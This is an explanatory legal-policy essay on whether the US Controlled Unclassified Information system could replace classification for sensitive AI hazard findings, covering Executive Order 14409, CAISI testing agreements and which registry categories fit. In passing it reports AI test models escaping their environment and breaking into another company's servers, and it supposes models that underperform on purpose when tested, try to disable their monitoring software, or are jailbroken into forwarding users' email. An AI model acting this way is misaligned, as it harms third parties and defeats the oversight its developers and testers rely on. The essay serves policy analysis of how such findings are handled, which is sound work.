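# Controlled Unclassified Information as an alternative to classifying AI hazard findings

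## What CUI is and why it is compared with classification

Controlled Unclassified Information (CUI) is the US government's category for information that is sensitive but not classified. It includes personal records, police investigation files and business secrets that companies have given to regulators. Agencies mark this information, store it with some care and limit who receives it, but no general rule requires readers to hold a security clearance or work in a guarded room. That makes CUI a candidate for protecting the dangerous things that companies and federal testers learn about AI systems, or learn by using them.

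An AI hazard finding is a result showing that an AI system can cause or enable serious harm, or a dangerous discovery made with AI, such as a weakness in widely used software. Suppose a developer's model, during testing, finds a flaw in a program that thousands of hospitals run. The company that maintains the program needs the full details to write a fix. The hospitals need to know enough to protect themselves until the fix arrives, and other AI developers may want to check whether their own models can find the same flaw. But an attacker who obtained the write-up could use it immediately to break into hospital systems. A government tester who discovers a way to make a model give real help with a biological weapon has a similar problem, but the defenders are other AI companies and perhaps the firms that synthesize DNA. In both cases, the finder wants to share the information with a fairly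 large group of people, most of them in private companies, and keep it from everyone else.

### What classification demands

Classification is the government's established channel for dangerous information. The White House's *Classified National Security Information* (2009), better known as Executive Order 13526, sets the rules. An official with classification authority may classify information owned or controlled by the government, or produced by or for it, if disclosure could reasonably be expected to damage national security and the official can identify or describe the damage. The level depends on the expected harm, with Confidential for damage, Secret for serious damage, and Top Secret for exceptionally grave damage. The information must also fall under one of eight headings. Several would suit an AI hazard finding, including cryptology, vulnerabilities of systems and infrastructure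 relating to national security, and the development of weapons of mass destruction.

So a finding that the government holds will often be eligible for classification, but classifying it makes it harder to share. To see classified information, a person must have been judged eligible by an agency, have signed a nondisclosure agreement, and need to know the particular information. The first condition is what people usually mean by a security clearance. Under Executive Order 12968 (American Presidency Project text), it depends on a favorable decision on a background investigation. Need to know is a separate condition, so even a Top Secret clearance does not entitle its holder to read everything classified at that level.

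Nobody may take classified information off official premises without authorization, and agencies must set up controls that keep unauthorized people out of any network that stores or carries it. An AI company's ordinary laptops, chat channels and code repositories would not meet these requirements. The most sensitive intelligence material has to stay in a specially built and accredited room called a sensitive compartmented information facility (SCIF).

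A company that wants to work with classified material also needs a facility clearance, which it cannot request itself. A sponsor must first submit the request to the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) and show why the company needs classified access, according to the law firm Cooley in Cooley GO's *Facility Security Clearance Basics*. That is awkward for a developer whose only connection with classified work is a finding it made itself. *Getting a Facility Clearance*, a guide on a recruitment site for cleared workers, lists the lack of an obvious need for classified access among the top reasons for rejection.

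Around September 2026, ClearanceJobs, a news site on the same trade, reported that an industry applicant's first Top Secret clearance took 243 days, including 97 for the investigation and 126 for the decision on its results. A first Secret clearance took 197 days. *QPR Legacy Metrics (FY26 Q2)*, a federal progress report on personnel vetting, gives lower government-wide averages for the last quarter of 2025, at 205 days for Top Secret and 92 for Secret, but these leave out the slowest tenth of cases. There is no comparable figure for facility clearances. The recruitment site's guide quotes DCSA as unable to give a timeline "due to many variables", though DCSA aims to vet 90% of facility packages within 14 days of receiving them.

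An AI developer can still work with classified findings by getting a few employees cleared and sending them to a government building to read what they need. But those employees cannot explain the problem to the uncleared engineers who would have to fix it. Executive Order 13526 allows an agency head to disclose classified information to people without clearances in an emergency, to respond to an imminent threat to life or to defend the homeland. However, the agency must keep both the information disclosed and the number of recipients to a minimum. Fixing a software flaw may require telling hundreds of people, and there may be no single moment of emergency.

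The government could also speed up the vetting. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June 2026, gave defense, energy and intelligence officials 120 days to develop partnerships with willing AI companies. These partnerships may include help with "personnel vetting", but the memorandum does not specify what kind of vetting or promise clearances to company staff. Faster vetting would in any case do little for the hospital or the software maintainer downstream.

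### The tier between classified and uncontrolled

Federal rules sort the government's information into three tiers. Classified information is the top tier. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Controlled Unclassified Information (CUI)* (2016) calls the bottom tier "uncontrolled unclassified information". Agencies must still keep this information on properly secured systems, but it carries no special limits on sharing. CUI is the middle tier, which is roughly the government's unclassified information that a law, regulation or government-wide policy requires or permits agencies to control.

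CUI is also the only tier between classified and uncontrolled information. The regulation bars agencies from controlling unclassified information except in ways consistent with the CUI program. An agency that wants to restrict an AI hazard finding it holds must therefore choose between classification and CUI, which is the main reason for comparing them. A company that keeps its own finding to itself is in a different position, since neither system applies to information merely because it is dangerous.

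Classification depends on an official's judgment about damage to national security, whereas CUI requires an authorizing law, meaning a law, regulation or government-wide policy that already covers the type of information. An official cannot mark a finding as CUI without an authorizing law, even if convinced that the finding is dangerous.

That limit comes from the program's history. Before 2010, agencies made up their own labels for unclassified material they wanted to withhold, such as "For Official Use Only" and "Sensitive But Unclassified." The Information Security Oversight Office (2016) put the number of different markings at more than 100. In 2006, the National Security Archive, a group at George Washington University that presses for the release of government records, audited these "pseudo-secrets" and found 28 separate, uncoordinated policies, according to its *New Obama Order Standardizes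 and Limits Pseudo-Secrets* (2010). As a result, some sensitive documents went without adequate protection, while officials in one agency withheld material that colleagues in another were entitled to see, because nobody could be sure what the other agency's label meant.

The first attempt at a common system, also called CUI, was a memorandum issued in May 2008 under President George W. Bush. It applied within the Information Sharing Environment, the arrangements for passing terrorism information between agencies that developed after the attacks of September 2001. The National Security Archive regarded it as a new tier of secrecy. President Obama rescinded the memorandum on 4 November 2010 with Executive Order 13556, *Controlled Unclassified Information* (2010). The Information Sharing Environment's *Controlled Unclassified Information (CUI) Expanded Beyond the ISE* describes how the new order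 widened the program to the whole executive branch. The order also tied every category to an existing legal basis and required agencies to leave information unmarked if they had significant doubt about its designation. Advocates of open government welcomed the order as a restraint on secrecy, although the system might now have to cover instructions for attacking a hospital.

The order made the National Archives responsible for the program, and the Archives delegated the work to its Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO). ISOO also oversees classification under Executive Order 13526, so one office writes the government-wide directives for both systems. It approves the CUI categories and publishes them in the CUI Registry, a public list of the types of information agencies may mark as CUI. According to the National Coalition for History, the registry opened on 4 November 2011, exactly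 a year after the order and on the deadline the order set.

The Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO) published draft detailed rules in May 2015 and received 245 comments from 29 respondents. The final rule took effect on 14 November 2016, six years after the order. Some commenters had asked for stricter controls and others for looser ones. ISOO refused both, explaining that the program aims both to protect information and to make it easier to share with authorized people, and that these aims may compete. It wanted common controls as much for sharing as for protection, since an agency can pass on a document more readily when it knows that the recipient will protect it to the same standard.

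Universities and research bodies objected that NIST SP 800-171, the security standard for outside computer systems, would be very expensive for them. ISOO answered that the government still has a duty to protect information after sharing it with others. The CUI rule binds agencies directly and outsiders only through the agreements they sign, but an AI developer that accepts CUI under such an agreement takes on real obligations to protect it.

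The CUI program remains in force, although agencies have been slow to implement it. On 2 September 2026, the director of the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO) signed new implementation guidance, announced in *ISOO Notices 2026-07* (2026).

### Executive Order 14409

For most of its history, CUI had little to do with AI. The choice between CUI and classification became a practical one when President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June 2026. The order sets up several flows of sensitive information between AI developers and the government, but specifies classification for only one of them.

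Section 3(a) required a group of agencies, including the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, to develop "a classified benchmarking process" within 60 days. The process was to measure what AI models can do in cyber operations and set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides which models qualify. The agencies are to share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". Lawyers at Ropes & Gray pointed out to clients that, with classified criteria, a developer may not know in advance whether its model meets the threshold. If the assessment of a model is also classified, a developer with no cleared staff could not read it.

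Section 3(b), by contrast, directs the same agencies to design a voluntary framework. Under it, a developer may ask whether its model is covered, and may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", whom the developer and the government choose together. The access is subject to "appropriate" requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, use and nondisclosure. The section does not designate the framework as classified, and the order never mentions CUI. The requirements could be CUI controls, a private nondisclosure agreement or some mixture, and Ropes & Gray's lawyers noted that the details remained to be negotiated. Under section 3(c), none of this may be read as requiring a license to release a model.

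The confidentiality terms in section 3(b) apply to the government's access to the model. The text does not specify how to handle what testers find through that access, or what a developer tells them about its own tests. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which explains the order to members of Congress, says participating companies may face closer questions about the results of their red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave). It also warns that gathering sensitive model details and threat data in federal systems could make those systems a target.

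Section 2(d) creates a third flow by requiring agencies to form an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse within 30 days. The clearinghouse is to collaborate voluntarily with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure to find and confirm software vulnerabilities, prioritize fixes and coordinate the distribution of patches. Elsewhere, the order's examples of infrastructure operators include rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities. Few of these are likely to employ anyone with a security clearance, and a patch doesn't help until they install it.

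Before the order, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, already had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to major new models before and after release. Its testing unit is now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The order greatly increased the number of agencies and companies involved and set a time limit on the work. An engineer who applied for a Secret clearance on the first day of a 30-day testing window could not expect an answer until long after the window had closed.

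It is hard for outsiders to tell how the government has filled the gap in section 3(b). Officials finished the framework in August 2026 but did not publish it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). It was still unpublished in mid-October, when Conner discussed what the public did not know about it in *The Many Open Questions* (2026).

CUI can replace classification for a finding only if the finding counts as the government's information and an authorizing law covers it. Even then, its usefulness depends on whether a company's own computers, secured to the CUI standard, can keep out a determined foreign intelligence service, and whether an uncleared engineer at a software firm, perhaps one who is not an American citizen, can lawfully receive the finding within days. A journalist or a competitor might also request the finding under the Freedom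 of Information Act (FOIA), which gives the public a right to agency records unless an exemption applies, and a CUI marking does not by itself determine how the agency must answer. CUI's usefulness also depends on what the government can do to someone who leaks the finding.

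## When an AI developer's finding becomes CUI

Whether a finding can be CUI depends first on who made it, for whom, and who holds it. A company's private discovery of a way to shut down a power grid can therefore fall outside the system, even though a routine test result held by a federal agency falls inside it.

Section 2002.4(h) of the Code of Federal Regulations defines CUI as information that the government "creates or possesses", or that someone else creates or possesses "for or on behalf of the Government". The information also needs an authorizing law and a category in the CUI Registry. We assume for now that it has both.

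### The definition, clause by clause

"Creates" covers, for example, a government tester's write-up of an experiment. "Possesses" is much broader, because the government does not have to own the information or have helped produce it. If an AI company emails a report to a federal agency, the agency possesses it.

The regulation defines "on behalf of" an agency but not "for" an agency. A company acts on behalf of an agency when it runs a computer system, or maintains or collects information, in order to process, store or transmit federal information. The work must not be incidental to supplying the government with a product or service. A cloud company that an agency pays to host its test database would meet this definition. A developer that sells the agency a chatbot subscription and ends up with a few government documents in its customer-support files probably would not. "For" presumably also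 covers work that an agency has commissioned, such as a test report written under contract.

The definition also excludes some private information. Information that a body outside the executive branch "possesses and maintains in its own systems" is not CUI if it did not come from an agency and neither an agency nor anyone acting for one created or possessed it. *The CUI Program* (2024), by lawyers writing in The Government Contractor, treats this as a test of origin, so that information is CUI only if it came from an agency or someone created it for one. That reading works for a file that never leaves the company, but it is too narrow for a copy that an agency receives, because possession by the government is enough under the main definition.

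### An internal finding that the developer never shares

If a developer's own testers discover that a model can help an amateur culture a dangerous virus, and the write-up stays on the company's servers, the write-up isn't CUI. The company may publish the result, show it to a competitor or tell nobody, subject to its other legal obligations. Some statutes, including those on export controls, bind private holders directly.

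Only an executive agency can designate information as CUI or approve its designation, so a developer gains no protection by stamping "CUI" on an internal report. Marking information that doesn't qualify as CUI counts as misuse under the regulation.

This leaves developers a lot of discretion. In July 2026, AI models under internal testing at OpenAI escaped their test environment and broke into servers belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI published a 37-page technical report on 26 August. The same day, METR and Redwood Research, two outside groups that OpenAI had invited to investigate, published an analysis based on about 1,300 transcripts of the AI agents' activity. *Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint* (2026), which the non-profit Protect Democracy filed in a lawsuit over government secrecy about AI testing, cites the episode as an example of useful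 openness. The CUI rules would not have required OpenAI to publish anything, and they would not have let an agency withhold details that OpenAI had gathered for its own purposes.

### The same report sent to CAISI

If the developer voluntarily sends its virus report to CAISI, the agency's copy can be CUI because the agency now possesses it. If the copy qualifies, CAISI must mark it before passing it on, even if it arrived unmarked. Authorized holders, the people and organizations permitted to handle CUI, must follow the handling rules even when the label is missing.

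The better reading is that the developer's original stays free of CUI controls unless the developer has agreed otherwise. The company wrote the file for itself rather than receiving it from an agency, and the regulation binds outsiders only by agreement. A very literal reader might still conclude that the file has lost the benefit of the exclusion because an agency now possesses the same information.

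The developer could therefore put the report on its website the next morning. CAISI's staff would still have to treat their copy as CUI until the agency removed the controls, because publication by someone else does not count as an official release. Agencies are supposed to decontrol information as soon as practicable once it no longer needs protection.

If CAISI forwards the report to a second developer, that company's copy came from an agency, so the exclusion doesn't cover it. An agreement could then oblige the second company to protect a report that the first is free to publish. This is odd, but it lets a developer volunteer a discovery without losing control of it. However, CUI cannot stop the original developer from disclosing the finding. To do that, the government needs a nondisclosure agreement or some other legal power.

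### CAISI's own test results

When CAISI tests a model, the government creates the results. If CAISI sends them to the developer, the company's copy can also be CUI because the information came from an agency. The developer's duty to protect that copy still depends on an agreement. Without one, the agency can only encourage the developer to protect it. A memorandum of understanding counts as an agreement under the regulation, and NIST's early agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI took that form.

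It is harder to tell whether test transcripts are CUI, because the definition has no rule for information that two parties produce together. Government employees write the questions and score the answers, but the developer's model generates the answers. If the model runs on the developer's servers, the company may already have a log of the questions and answers before CAISI sends it anything.

NIST has dealt with this problem by contract in ARIA, a separate research program that tests chatbots on harmless tasks such as planning meals. The program's template contract, NIST's *Data Transfer Agreement*, does not mention CUI. It allows both NIST and the developer to record the conversations. NIST may publish anonymized logs and results, and may share them with other developers in the program. The developer may release its own system's replies but not the rest of the logs, which include the users'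 questions.

Those terms would suit few hazard findings, since NIST keeps the right to publish almost everything. Still, the template shows that an agreement can divide a transcript between the parties and give each party different disclosure rights. An agreement on dangerous capabilities could divide a transcript the same way but require both sides to keep the sensitive parts confidential.

A developer will also want to investigate what CAISI tells it. Suppose CAISI reports that a certain style of prompt defeats a model's safeguards, and the company's engineers run experiments to find out why. The new measurements are the company's own work, and there is a good argument that they fall within the exclusion. The exclusion is harder to apply to the engineers' write-up, because it will probably repeat what CAISI told them.

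### Paraphrasing government results

Rewording CAISI's results doesn't remove the controls. The regulation treats "re-use" as a form of handling, and defines it as incorporating, restating or paraphrasing information from its original form in a new document.

Developers often publish a long report on a new model's abilities and risks when they release the model. If one paragraph of the report summarizes a CAISI result that is CUI, that paragraph is CUI too. The whole report needs protection as long as it contains that paragraph, but the company's own results elsewhere in it do not become government information, so the developer can cut the paragraph and publish the rest.

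The developer can tell which parts of CAISI's results are sensitive much more easily if CAISI has marked them paragraph by paragraph. The CUI regulation encourages agencies to do this but generally doesn't require it for unclassified documents. If a 50-page report has only a banner at the top, the developer has to ask which parts are sensitive or leave out more than it needs to.

The developer may also ask the agency to decontrol the result. Decontrol ends the handling duties but does not authorize public release, so a careful developer would ask for permission to publish in the same request. A developer on a tight publication schedule would do better to settle this procedure before testing begins.

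### A finding made under a government contract

A contract can make a finding CUI before the government has seen it. Suppose an agency pays a developer to test whether the developer's model can attack the control systems of water plants. The developer is creating the results for the government, so they can be CUI while they are still on its own servers. If the same engineers ran the same experiment at the developer's expense and for its own purposes, the results would not be CUI.

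Many cases will be less clear. A developer might sell its standard model to the Pentagon and then discover a serious flaw during the routine testing it does for all its customers. The sale alone doesn't mean the company did the testing for the Pentagon. If the contract requires the company to report such flaws, the report it sends can be CUI under the possession test. The company's original results may also be CUI if the contract makes the testing itself part of the work. The regulation's definition of government records also includes material that a contractor creates and an agency controls under their agreement.

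Contractors do not always know whether information they hold is CUI. An article in The Government Contractor quotes advice from the National Archives that contractors should not follow CUI requirements or apply CUI markings until a contract or agreement directs them to, and should send questions about the status of information to the contracting office. The article also says the Defense Department often fails to identify CUI properly. A finding might therefore meet the legal definition of CUI without anyone having told the engineers who made it.

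Outsiders can rarely check what AI developers have agreed to. The Intercept (2026) obtained records of Pentagon contracts with AI developers by suing under the Freedom of Information Act.

### What is public about the CAISI agreements

Five developers are known to have testing agreements with CAISI. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* announced memoranda of understanding with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024, when CAISI was still called the U.S. AI Safety Institute. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased advanced models.

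CAISI had also renegotiated its earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. A spokesperson confirmed that both partnerships continued under updated memoranda, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

The tests can produce very sensitive results. Developers frequently give CAISI versions of their models with safeguards reduced or removed, so that testers can see what the models can do without their usual refusals. Evaluators from across the government may take part, and they give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, an interagency group, so a finding could reach several agencies soon after a test.

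The agreements also allow testing in classified environments. If an official classified the results, they could not be CUI. However, NIST's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, which uses the unit's new name, describes the unit's job as leading unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security. CUI is a natural candidate for the sensitive results of those evaluations.

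NIST does not appear to have published the agreements. Its May announcement says they support information-sharing and voluntary product improvements, but does not state who owns the results, who may publish them or whether CUI rules apply. The Congressional Research Service noted in July 2026 that the original agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency about testing. Other NIST agreements are not a safe guide to the missing terms, because the ARIA template concerns a different program and CAISI's research agreement with OpenMined, a non-profit that builds software for secure computation, is a different type of agreement.

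The separate White House framework is no easier to examine. Protect Democracy sued four agencies on 1 September 2026 to obtain the framework's text and the terms on which companies take part. The complaint does not seek the CAISI agreements, so even if the group wins completely, the public might not learn how CAISI and the developers divide rights over test results.

CAISI's publications are now less of a guide to what it shares. In November 2026, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported that CAISI had stopped publishing its research. A developer is therefore more likely to hold a government finding that nobody outside the testing arrangement has seen, and to need clear instructions about what it may repeat. Unpublished results don't automatically become CUI.

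### How far classification law reaches

Classification would not cover purely private findings either. A developer's self-funded internal report on its own model fails the test of government ownership or control in Executive Order 13526, the White House order on classification. Even if an official correctly judged that publishing the report would gravely damage national security, the order would give the official no authority to classify it.

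CUI requires only that the government possess the information, which it does once the developer shares its report. Classification requires that the government own or control the information, or that the information be produced by or for the government. An earlier order, Executive Order 12958, defined control as the originating agency's authority to regulate access to information. By that definition, CAISI would not control a company's report merely by receiving it, because CAISI did not originate the information. CAISI could therefore have a stronger basis for treating its copy as CUI than for classifying it. An analysis that CAISI wrote itself would be government information under either system.

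The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 defines a type of classified information called Restricted Data. It covers all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material such as plutonium, and the use of that material to produce energy, unless the government has declassified the data or removed it from the category. The definition does not depend on who produced or owns the data. People often call such information "born secret" because it can be classified from the moment someone works it out, without an official first deciding to classify it.

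An AI model running on a private company's servers could therefore produce Restricted Data by working out an undisclosed detail of a nuclear weapon, even if no agency had commissioned the work or received a copy. It is unclear how far the government can enforce this against private researchers. In 1979 it obtained an injunction against *The Progressive*, a magazine that planned to publish an article on how the hydrogen bomb works, but dropped the case after similar information appeared elsewhere. No appeals court ruled on whether the restriction was constitutional.

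Under the Atomic Energy Act, information can be classified from the moment it is created, but this applies only to nuclear information. If a model finds a flaw in hospital software or a way to make a virus more dangerous, the finding is not automatically classified.

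## Which CUI categories could cover AI hazard findings

CAISI can mark its copy of a developer's virus report as CUI only if an authorizing law and a category in the CUI Registry cover that type of information, however dangerous the virus is.

### What counts as an authorizing law

Under section 2002.4(nn) of the Code of Federal Regulations, information qualifies as CUI only if a law, regulation or government-wide policy requires agencies to control it or specifically permits them to. The permission can be indirect, as when a statute makes an agency "responsible for protecting" certain information, or provides that the agency "may" release it, which implies that it may also refuse. An agency's general authority to make decisions or assess risks does not count, whatever its source, so CAISI's job of evaluating dangerous AI capabilities gives it no power under the CUI rules to control what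 it learns. The rules also bar agencies from citing FOIA exemptions as a ground for control.

Section 2002.12 limits agencies to the categories in the Registry. Each entry cites the laws behind the category, so a developer that receives a marked finding can check whether the cited law covers the finding. The developer may first have to ask the agency which category it used, since a document's banner can be just "CUI".

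### CUI Basic and CUI Specified

The authorizing law also determines how agencies must handle the information. If the law calls for protection without specifying how, the information is CUI Basic, and the uniform default rules apply. If the law sets particular handling rules that differ from the defaults, the information is CUI Specified, and holders follow those rules. If those rules are incomplete, covering who may see the information but not how to store it, for example, the information is still CUI Specified, and the defaults apply to whatever the law leaves out.

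The *Basic CUI User Awareness Training* (2026) from the Department of Commerce, CAISI's parent department, tells staff that Specified is not a "higher level" of CUI but "simply different". A single category can contain both Specified and Basic information, because the status depends on which law an agency relies on. Export-controlled information, for example, has one banner for its Specified authorities and another for its Basic ones.

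A law written for AI hazard findings could therefore set its own rules about which companies receive them and how quickly, whereas an agency that relies on an older law has to follow that law's existing rules.

### No category for AI

The CUI Registry has no AI category. A March 2026 copy of the National Archives' list contains more than 120 categories, from ammonium nitrate to witness protection, and none concerns AI models or their behavior. The change log in the National Archives' *CUI Registry*, as displayed in June 2026, had no entries after September 2022, and no earlier entry added an AI category. ISOO issued a notice on AI in March 2026, listed in the National Archives' *ISOO Notices*, but it covers the responsible use of CUI and classified information with AI.

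An agency that holds an AI hazard finding must therefore fit it into a category created for another purpose. How well it fits depends on the kind of finding.

### Software flaws and ways around safeguards

Software flaws are the AI hazard findings that best fit a CUI category, information systems vulnerability information. The National Archives' *CUI Category* page describes this as information that could harm information systems if agencies did not protect it. The page cites two provisions of federal information security law, 44 USC 3554 and 3555(f), and lists both as Basic. The first makes agency heads responsible for securing their agencies' information and systems. The second requires agencies, and those who evaluate their security, to protect information whose disclosure could weaken that security.

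If a model finds a flaw in a database program that both federal agencies and hospitals run, the write-up fits the category well, because an attacker who read it could break into government systems. The fit is weaker if only private hospitals run the program. The category's description is not limited to federal systems, but the two statutes are mainly about the government's own security. This distinction may rarely matter, because most widely used software runs somewhere in the federal government.

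Jailbreaks, which are methods of bypassing a model's safeguards, are harder to place. Suppose an agency uses a commercial model to sort its email, and a tester finds a phrase that makes the model forward messages to a stranger. That is a weakness in a federal information system. But if the tester finds a phrase that makes the same model explain how to produce a nerve agent, the harm is to people rather than to any computer. An official could argue that the model is itself an information system and that defeating its safeguards is an adverse effect on it. That reading of the description is plausible, but it stretches statutes that Congress wrote to protect agencies' data and networks.

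Results about a model's general ability fit the category less well. If a test shows that a model can break into eight out of ten practice networks, an attacker can learn which model to use, but the result doesn't reveal a weakness in anybody's system.

The Department of Homeland Security has its own broader category, information systems vulnerability information – homeland. According to the National Archives, this includes information about current or developing technology that would help an adversary "close, counterfeit, or circumvent a process or system". This wording would cover many jailbreaks. However, CAISI could not easily borrow the category, because its first part deals with the department's internal systems and its second begins with harm to the department's objectives. The category is CUI Basic and has only provisional approval, dated 7 September 2018, whereas other categories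 cite a law.

### Export-controlled information and the June 2026 directive

Export controls restrict the transfer of sensitive goods and knowledge to foreign countries and foreign nationals. In 2015, the National Archives described the export control category as including license applications and information on items covered by the Export Administration Regulations and the International Traffic in Arms Regulations. The Export Administration Regulations cover civilian items with possible military uses, and the arms regulations cover military items. The category has both Basic and Specified authorities. A smaller category, export controlled research, is Basic and is based on 15 CFR 734.8(b), according to the National Archives. That provision covers the review of research before publication, so it would mainly concern findings from universities and similar bodies.

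In June 2026 the government used export law to respond to a danger in an AI model. On 12 June, ten days after President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter, which tells a company that it needs a license for particular exports. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter required Anthropic to get a license before exporting or transferring its Mythos and Fable models, including to any foreign person anywhere in the world. The restriction also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic responded by disabling Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for every customer.

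A hazard finding seems to have prompted the letter. According to Mondaq's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, Anthropic indicated that officials were worried about a possible way to bypass safeguards that limit Fable 5's use for some cybersecurity tasks, such as finding software vulnerabilities. Anthropic called the problem narrow and said it had received no detailed written support for the government's position. The government did not publish the letter, so Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) relied on Anthropic's account, in which the letter cited only "national security authorities".

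From what is public, the letter controlled the models and not the description of the bypass. The letter could not be the authorizing law for treating a finding as CUI, because an order addressed to one company is not a law, regulation, or government-wide policy. The export regulations behind it might be, since they are already in the Registry, but an official would need to show that they cover the finding.

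The Code of Federal Regulations' *The Commerce Control List* (1996) covers commodities, software and "technology", which in export law means roughly the information needed to develop, produce or use an item. Notes on how a developer trained a controlled model could well be technology for that model. A prompt that defeats the model's safeguards is a doubtful case, because although it is in one sense information about using the model, people can operate the model without it.

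Other findings are more likely to qualify because of what the model has produced. The control list includes dangerous pathogens and certain kinds of intrusion software, along with technology for making them. If a model worked out a new production method for a listed pathogen, the method might be export-controlled even though the model was not. But the export regulations generally don't cover published information, and much of a model's help may consist of finding and organizing published papers.

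A finding could also fall under the category through a license application, which a developer might have to file to get a model back on the market. If the developer explains a bypass and its remedy in the application, the government's copy fits the category because it is a license application. But this route covers only the application, and the tester who found the bypass might have sent the same details to CAISI in an ordinary email.

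The episode was too short to settle much. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) described the use of export law as unprecedented and open to legal question, since it targeted the mere use of a model. Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5* (2026) records that the department ended the controls on 30 June. It did so after Anthropic had added safeguards, according to the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's advanced Mythos and Fable models*. In the announcement quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026), Lutnick confirmed that the models no longer needed a license even for "deemed exports", which include showing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States. Ending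 the controls also removed whatever basis the letter gave for treating information about the two models as export-controlled.

Export control would be an awkward basis for sharing hazard findings, because a software company with foreign engineers might need a license before the people best placed to fix a flaw could read about it.

### Military technology and critical infrastructure

Controlled technical information is technical information with a military or space application. Its authorizing law is 48 CFR 252.204-7012, a clause in defense contracts, and the National Archives lists the category as CUI Specified. Documents in this category must carry one of the Pentagon's distribution statements, standard labels showing who may receive the document.

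The Department of Defense's *Controlled Technical Information* page interprets "military or space application" broadly, to include software and instructions that someone could adapt to design, build or operate military equipment. It gives test reports as an example. So a contractor's test report showing that a drone's targeting model misidentifies ambulances under certain lighting falls in this category, as does a model's new design for a missile component. A flaw in a general-purpose chatbot probably doesn't become controlled technical information merely because soldiers use it.

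For civilian infrastructure, the main candidate is general critical infrastructure information. This category is Basic, and the National Archives lists its authority as the National Security Memorandum on Critical Infrastructure Security and Resilience, a presidential document. Oddly, the Registry's description defines the infrastructure rather than the information, as systems and assets so vital that losing them could have a debilitating effect on security, the economy or public health. A model's plan for disabling a regional power grid would presumably qualify, while a flaw in one small clinic's billing software probably would not.

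Some narrower categories also apply to infrastructure. The National Archives describes the Defense Department's critical infrastructure category as covering only infrastructure that the department owns or that others operate for it. That would suit a finding about a fuel pipeline on a military base. Critical energy infrastructure information is Specified and covers parts of the energy sector, while water assessments have a Basic category. Nuclear and transport security have separate regimes. Private companies can volunteer information about infrastructure weaknesses under the Protected Critical Infrastructure Information program, which is Specified.

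Each of these categories covers a finding only if it identifies something an attacker could damage, such as a pump or a substation. A finding that a model is generally good at planning attacks may not identify any particular piece of infrastructure, so the categories may not cover it.

### Biological and chemical hazards

No category in the Registry covers biological hazards as such. The Registry has categories for genetic information and health information, but these protect the privacy of patients and other individuals, so they don't cover a finding that a model can guide a novice through culturing a virus.

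Three CUI categories concern chemical hazards, but they are narrower than their names suggest, and none clearly covers a new recipe for a nerve agent. Chemical-terrorism vulnerability information, which has both Basic and Specified authorities, comes from federal rules on the security of chemical plants, so it would suit a finding about how to get past a particular plant's defenses. Toxic substances, a Specified category, covers information that companies give regulators under the Toxic Substances Control Act. Ammonium nitrate, also Specified, comes from a law on sales of that fertilizer, which can also be used in bombs.

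No CUI category therefore naturally fits the virus report from the start of this section, even though findings of this kind worry governments a great deal. If the report contains technology for producing a listed pathogen, CAISI could mark it as export-controlled. Otherwise CAISI would have to treat it as the developer's business information.

### Deceptive or uncontrolled behavior

The CUI categories are least suited to findings about how a model behaves when nobody has asked it to do harm. Testers might discover that a model performs badly on purpose when it detects an evaluation, or that it tries to disable the software that monitors it. Such a finding may involve no software flaw, weapon, or identifiable target. The hazard lies in the model's own tendencies, and none of the authorizing laws listed in the Registry is about those tendencies.

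Sometimes only part of a finding will fit a CUI category. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's servers in July 2026, a description of the weakness they exploited could have counted as vulnerability information if an agency had held it. An analysis of what led the models to attack the servers would have been much harder to fit into that category.

The remaining category is general proprietary business information. The National Archives describes it as covering material about a company's products, business or activities, including trade secrets, product research and performance specifications. A confidential report on a model's deceptive behavior fits this description because it is about a product. The category has both Basic and Specified authorities. The examples on the Department of Defense's *General Proprietary Business Information* page repeat wording from the Trade Secrets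 Act, 18 USC 1905. That statute forbids federal employees to disclose business secrets they learn through their work, including through the government's own examinations, unless the law authorizes disclosure. The category could therefore arguably cover some of CAISI's own test results as well as reports from developers.

However, this category protects the company's commercial interests, not the public's safety. If the developer decides to publish its report, the reason for secrecy disappears, even if the report would help someone build a model that evades monitoring. The category also tends to restrict sharing with other AI developers because they are the company's competitors, though they are often the people who most need to know that a training method produces deceptive models. CAISI might have to ask the developer's permission before warning them.

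Some findings about deception may not need CUI controls. If a model behaves differently when it detects a test, publishing that fact helps other testers and gives an attacker little help. The case for control is stronger when the write-up includes a working method, such as training data that makes a model hide its intentions. A sensible rule would restrict the method and leave the general result open, but none of the existing categories makes that distinction.

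### Creating a new category

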